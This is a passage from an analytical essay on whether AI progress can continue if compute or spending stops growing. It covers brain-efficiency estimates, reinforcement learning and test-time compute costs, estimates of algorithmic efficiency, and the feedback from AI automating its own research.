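Carlsmith's estimate covers only arithmetic and assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough. At its peak, one H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, which matches his central estimate for a brain. Memory is a much bigger problem. If each of 10^14 synapses needed one byte, storing them would take 100 terabytes, the memory of about 1,250 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, those chips would draw about 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much as a brain.

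The brain stores and processes information in the same place, while a conventional computer constantly moves data between its memory and its processor. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. A learning method that suited the brain's hardware could be too slow to be practical on today's chips, so engineers might have to build different machines to use it.

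An AI system need not copy the brain, and it may need far fewer than 10^14 adjustable connections. Having fewer connections would remove much of the memory problem, but the brain's efficiency would then no longer be direct evidence of the resources the system would need.

### One example and its limits

In a shorter account of the same research, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough. A new bridge might need fewer, because the first builders may have wasted some, and you still wouldn't know how to lay them.

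The brain shows that a physical system can reach human-level ability with 5 megawatt-hours and a hundred million words, so human-level intelligence does not have to require as much energy and data as a frontier training run. Engineers still may not be able to match the brain, especially on the chips they already have. But evolution had to fit the brain inside a skull, feed it and build it from unreliable parts, without ever starting again from scratch. Carlsmith takes such constraints as a reason to think that a more efficient system may be possible.

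The human brain is a much less useful example for abilities beyond the human level, because it shows the resources needed for only roughly one level of ability. Nobody knows what a brain with ten times as many neurons could do, or whether the resources an efficient learner needs would rise gently beyond the human level or as steeply as they do for today's networks.

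## Whether progress continues when one input stops growing

The closest thing to an experiment on this question began in late 2024, when larger pretraining runs started to disappoint their developers. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic was behind schedule with its largest Claude 3.5 model. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources.

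A larger training run can follow the scaling law exactly and still bring a disappointingly small improvement. With a compute exponent of 1/6, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third. For a model at Chinchilla's scale, where most of the loss is irreducible, that lowers the total loss by only 4 percent.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a way to compare it with other models. Their method, which is also behind Epoch AI's capability index, assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that

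score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit better scores 73 percent. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks put all the models on one scale, even those that had never taken the same test.

GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run therefore produced a substantial gain, almost half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released five months before GPT-4.5, scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5, at 2.16.

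### Practice and longer answers

Developers turned to reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which reasoning models combine. In training, the model writes several chains of reasoning for a problem with a known answer, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. Over many problems, the model learns to use methods that tend to work, such as checking a step or starting again with another approach.

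Long reasoning helps because a network does only a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a chain of 10,000 tokens gets roughly 10,000 times the computation of a one-token answer. Each step can build on the intermediate results already written. A developer can also use test-time compute for separate attempts. If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, 20 independent attempts include at least one success 88 percent of the time, although the developer still needs a way to identify the correct one.

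Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* separates two sources of improvement in the first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning made answers somewhat better at the same length, but most of the gain came from much longer chains of thought (about 30 times as long in one example), which the models could use productively only after that training.

### What happened to capability

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A second Epoch AI analysis estimates that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That was five months before the first reasoning models, so they may not explain all of the acceleration, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

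Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, rose even more. When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. Over those 14 months, no known training run used more compute than Grok 4's.

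This period does not show what a halt in pretraining would do, because pretraining continued. METR's reading of OpenAI's loss chart suggests that pretraining improved faster in 2026 than before. Developers were also increasing several other inputs, including reinforcement learning, test-time compute and spending on data. Still, anyone who inferred from the reports of late 2024 that capability would soon level off was wrong.

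The timing was also favorable. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024, so a substitute was already working when the press reported the disappointing results two months later. If reinforcement learning runs into a similar problem, developers may not have the next technique ready.

### The same method, with a different source of information

Reasoning models belong to the existing paradigm as Genewein and colleagues define it, because they are still large transformers trained first on human text. Neither reinforcement learning nor test-time compute was new in 2024, since AlphaZero had already combined learning from its own games with a search before each move.

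Importantly, the model now learned from the results of its own attempts as well as from text. Learning from attempts is part of what Sutton and Silver had asked for, though they expected to move beyond this kind of system.

The turn to reasoning is therefore good evidence that deep learning had more than one way to improve, but it provides no evidence that another kind of learner could take over if all of those ways became too expensive.

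### The price of reinforcement learning

The new techniques also need large increases in compute for each gain in accuracy. OpenAI's o1 chart, which Ord had already criticized for its logarithmic scale, plots accuracy on a mathematics test against reinforcement learning compute in one panel and test-time compute in the other. Ord noticed that the slope for reinforcement learning is only half as steep. A roughly hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, while the same increase in test-time compute raised it from about 20 to 80 percent.

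At that rate, raising accuracy from 20 to 80 percent by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy on a similar test rising from 26 to 88 percent as compute grew 10,000-fold.

Ord then compares reinforcement learning and test-time compute with pretraining, where each GPT generation up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Other researchers had estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much test-time compute. Reinforcement learning compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute for the same improvement, so matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase. Ord attributes this to how little the model learns from each attempt. Per FLOP, reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth of the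 information that predicting text does.

Developers could accept such poor returns because they started with very little reinforcement learning. Suppose it initially uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. The first tenfold increase raises total training compute by 9 percent, from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. The second raises it to 2 times, and the third to 11 times. After that, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by nearly ten.

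xAI indicated that Grok 4 had reached the point where the two stages used equal compute. Writing in October 2025, Ord expected the other leading developers to get there soon and thought that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Only test-time compute would then be left to scale, and users pay for that every time they ask a question. Ord also regards it as giving a model more time to think, without making it more intelligent.

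Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this analysis but questions the numbers. OpenAI removed the values from the charts' horizontal axes, the charts have few data points, and better training methods can change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scale, an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost. The millionfold figure is even less reliable because it combines several rough estimates.

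The extra cost to users may also be temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. If an ability needs 1,000 times the test-time compute when it first appears, a decline at that pace would cancel the increase in cost in three to four and a half years.

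Capability kept rising in the year after Ord's warning, but this doesn't refute Ord's cost curve, which describes adding compute to reinforcement learning with a given method. Developers could also improve the method, the practice problems or the pretrained model. As Ord expected, they now use at least as much compute on the later stages of training as on pretraining, so scaling up those stages is no longer a small addition to total training compute.

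### How fast methods improve

If inputs stop growing, progress depends on how much more developers can get from the inputs they have. One common way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to choose a level of performance and track how quickly the least training compute any model has used to reach it falls over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and similar estimates and concludes that the compute needed falls severalfold a year, but that the rate is extremely uncertain.

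The slowest common estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, from the 2024 study that is the source of the 22,000-fold figure Gundlach's team tried to explain. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examines models from 2023 to 2025, is at the high end.

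| Estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study (pretraining, 2012 to 2023) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | – |
| Epoch AI's guess for all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

These estimates depend on a small number of models whose training compute outsiders have to guess. For instance, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to an absurd gain of more than 200 million-fold a year.

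Even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient, but their designs do not differ nearly that much. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

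Such figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. They therefore fairly measure how little compute a follower needs to catch up, but overstate how quickly the frontier could advance on a fixed budget.

The price that users pay for a given ability has fallen at least as fast, about 13-fold a year by Roodman's estimate. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Epoch has since warned that this comparison leaves out reasoning models and is especially vulnerable to distortion by models trained for the tests. Because prices also fall when sellers compete harder or accept lower profits, Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious figure for the underlying cost of running a fixed task, a decline of at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that requires $1 billion of computing today would require about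 $15,000 in eight years.

### If spending stopped growing

Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three factors. Chips have delivered about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Suppose investors then refuse to increase spending. Developers can still buy the same dollar value of chips every year, and those chips keep getting better, so effective compute grows by

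1.5 × 3 = 4.5

With a compute exponent of 1/6, reducible loss falls each year by a factor equal to the sixth root of these numbers. If all three factors keep growing, it falls by a factor of about 1.50 a year and halves in 1.7 years. If spending is frozen, it falls by a factor of about 1.28 a year and halves in 2.8 years. Progress slows by 38 percent but does not stop.

The difference can also be expressed in index points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a fitted slope of 6.5 index points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for every tenfold increase. It assumes that better algorithms count the same as more compute. Growth of 11.25-fold a year then adds about 16 points a year, close to the 14 Epoch AI observed, and growth of 4.5-fold adds about 10.

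A freeze in spending would probably depend partly on capability. If better models earn more money, companies can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in one version of their model. Investors are most likely to stop increasing their spending if the loop has failed, which could happen even while models are still improving.

### When better methods need larger runs

The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency would keep improving threefold a year if training runs grew more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Most of the historical gain they could account for came from changes whose advantage increases with scale, especially the move from LSTMs to transformers. If researchers invented nothing for five years but kept training larger transformers, the measured advantage over LSTMs would still grow every year. That growth would count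 as algorithmic progress if measured against an LSTM, but not against a transformer. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from spending on larger training runs rather than from new inventions.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version:

effective compute = min(A, T) × T

T is physical training compute and A is the level of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and after that a developer needs larger runs to benefit from them. Suppose A and T start equal. While better chips and higher spending increase T 3.75-fold a year, A grows only threefold, so it stays below T and effective compute grows 3.75 × 3 = 11.25-fold a year, as before. If spending stops growing, T grows only 1.5-fold a year and falls below A. Effective compute then grows 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold a year, and faster algorithmic progress would not raise that rate.

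| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to halve reducible loss | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and algorithms all improve | 11.25-fold | 1.7 | 16 |
| Spending frozen, algorithms unaffected | 4.5-fold | 2.8 | 10 |
| Spending frozen, algorithms need larger runs | 2.25-fold | 5.1 | 5 |

In the last case, progress slows to a third of its former pace. If chips also stopped improving, it would end.

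Two pieces of evidence suggest that the limit is less severe. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because this level of performance was fixed and very low, larger runs contributed nothing to the gain. However, many people have competed to reach that particular target, and some of their tricks may not work in large models.

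The other evidence is recent progress. If the largest runs have not grown since Grok 4, then gaining 14 index points a year would require efficiency to improve almost ninefold a year. Some of those points came from test-time compute, and some developers may have kept larger runs secret. Even so, under the extreme model, efficiency could not improve at anything close to that rate. Epoch AI thinks better data explains the past year's progress more easily than algorithms that depend on scale.

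Researchers also choose problems to suit their resources. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected training runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do. Similarly, once researchers treated text as scarce and compute as unlimited, they found ways to cut the data they needed severalfold.

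### Whether AI can do the research

AI systems might find better methods faster than people could. They already do a growing share of the work in AI laboratories, and an automated research system developed the entry that led the 2026 BabyLM table for models trained on 10 million words. If each improvement makes AI systems better at research, methods might improve fast enough to make up for spending that has stopped growing.

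Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. The condition is a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (research gained per index point) × (index points gained from efficiency) > 1

They set the first number at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. The third is the slope of 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher therefore has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Algorithms then become about 15 percent more efficient in the long run, which is enough to gain roughly one more point, and the cycle repeats.

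Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per index point from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it depends on the engineers' own judgment.

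At 9 percent, one point leads to a little under 0.6 of a point more, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of somewhat more than two points, including the first. Feedback of this strength more than doubles the benefit of any outside improvement but eventually dies away. The engineers' productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points to pass the threshold.

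The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate already exceeds. If they improve 2.2-fold, the threshold rises to about 21 percent. Research effort has also probably grown faster than threefold a year lately, which would lower the return. The calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for deciding whether the loop is strong enough today.

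The benefit per point is probably rising too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI finds that its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. These figures measure how much the researchers use AI, and only indirectly how much they benefit from it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a measure closer to output. It reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project added very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent to 8 percent in a year.

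### The shortage of experiments

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a week. A million artificial researchers could choose better experiments and learn more from the results, but they would still get only 100 results a week. The laboratory would also have to split its chips between running the researchers and running their experiments.

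Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and that most of the rest went to experiments. Small experiments can also mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Economists ask whether other inputs can substitute for the one that stops growing. If researchers can replace experiments with thought, a large supply of artificial researchers makes up for a shortage of chips. If researchers and chips are complements, like drivers and trucks, extra researchers soon add very little. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues, including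 Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models to stay useful. If they do, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could run fewer and fewer of them.

A direct test by METR supports the more cautious view. It measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of a small GPT-2-style model for a given amount of money. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent increase in speed. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. They seem to have used up the easy improvements without finding the harder ones. This was one task in mid-2026, and the agents have improved since.

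Some targets also leave little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. AI agents may do best on work like this, where a computer can measure success immediately. If so, they may produce a burst of progress that ends when only other kinds of problems remain. A new architecture or a much more data-efficient learner would matter more, but testing one takes longer and usually costs more.

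The argument that progress would continue depends on research that needs little extra compute. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might get large gains by designing better problems for reinforcement learning, or might find algorithms that human researchers have missed. It still leans toward the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, partly because people have searched hard for such algorithms and found few. An AI system could search much more widely, so people's limited success is only moderate evidence for a bottleneck.

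### Reports from the laboratories

Google DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration as of October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed an unusually strong model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment. Epoch AI also concluded that month that AI could not yet automate AI research.

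In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved sharply in the other direction. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Later that month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

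DeepMind's October report is better evidence about the recent past than about 2027. The company measured its own progress and had no obvious reason to understate it, but the models are changing quickly and a feedback loop can strengthen within a few months. Even if an AI system replaced the best researchers, it would still need chips to do their work. If spending froze in the same year, the system would have to find improvements with a supply of compute that grew only as fast as chips got better.
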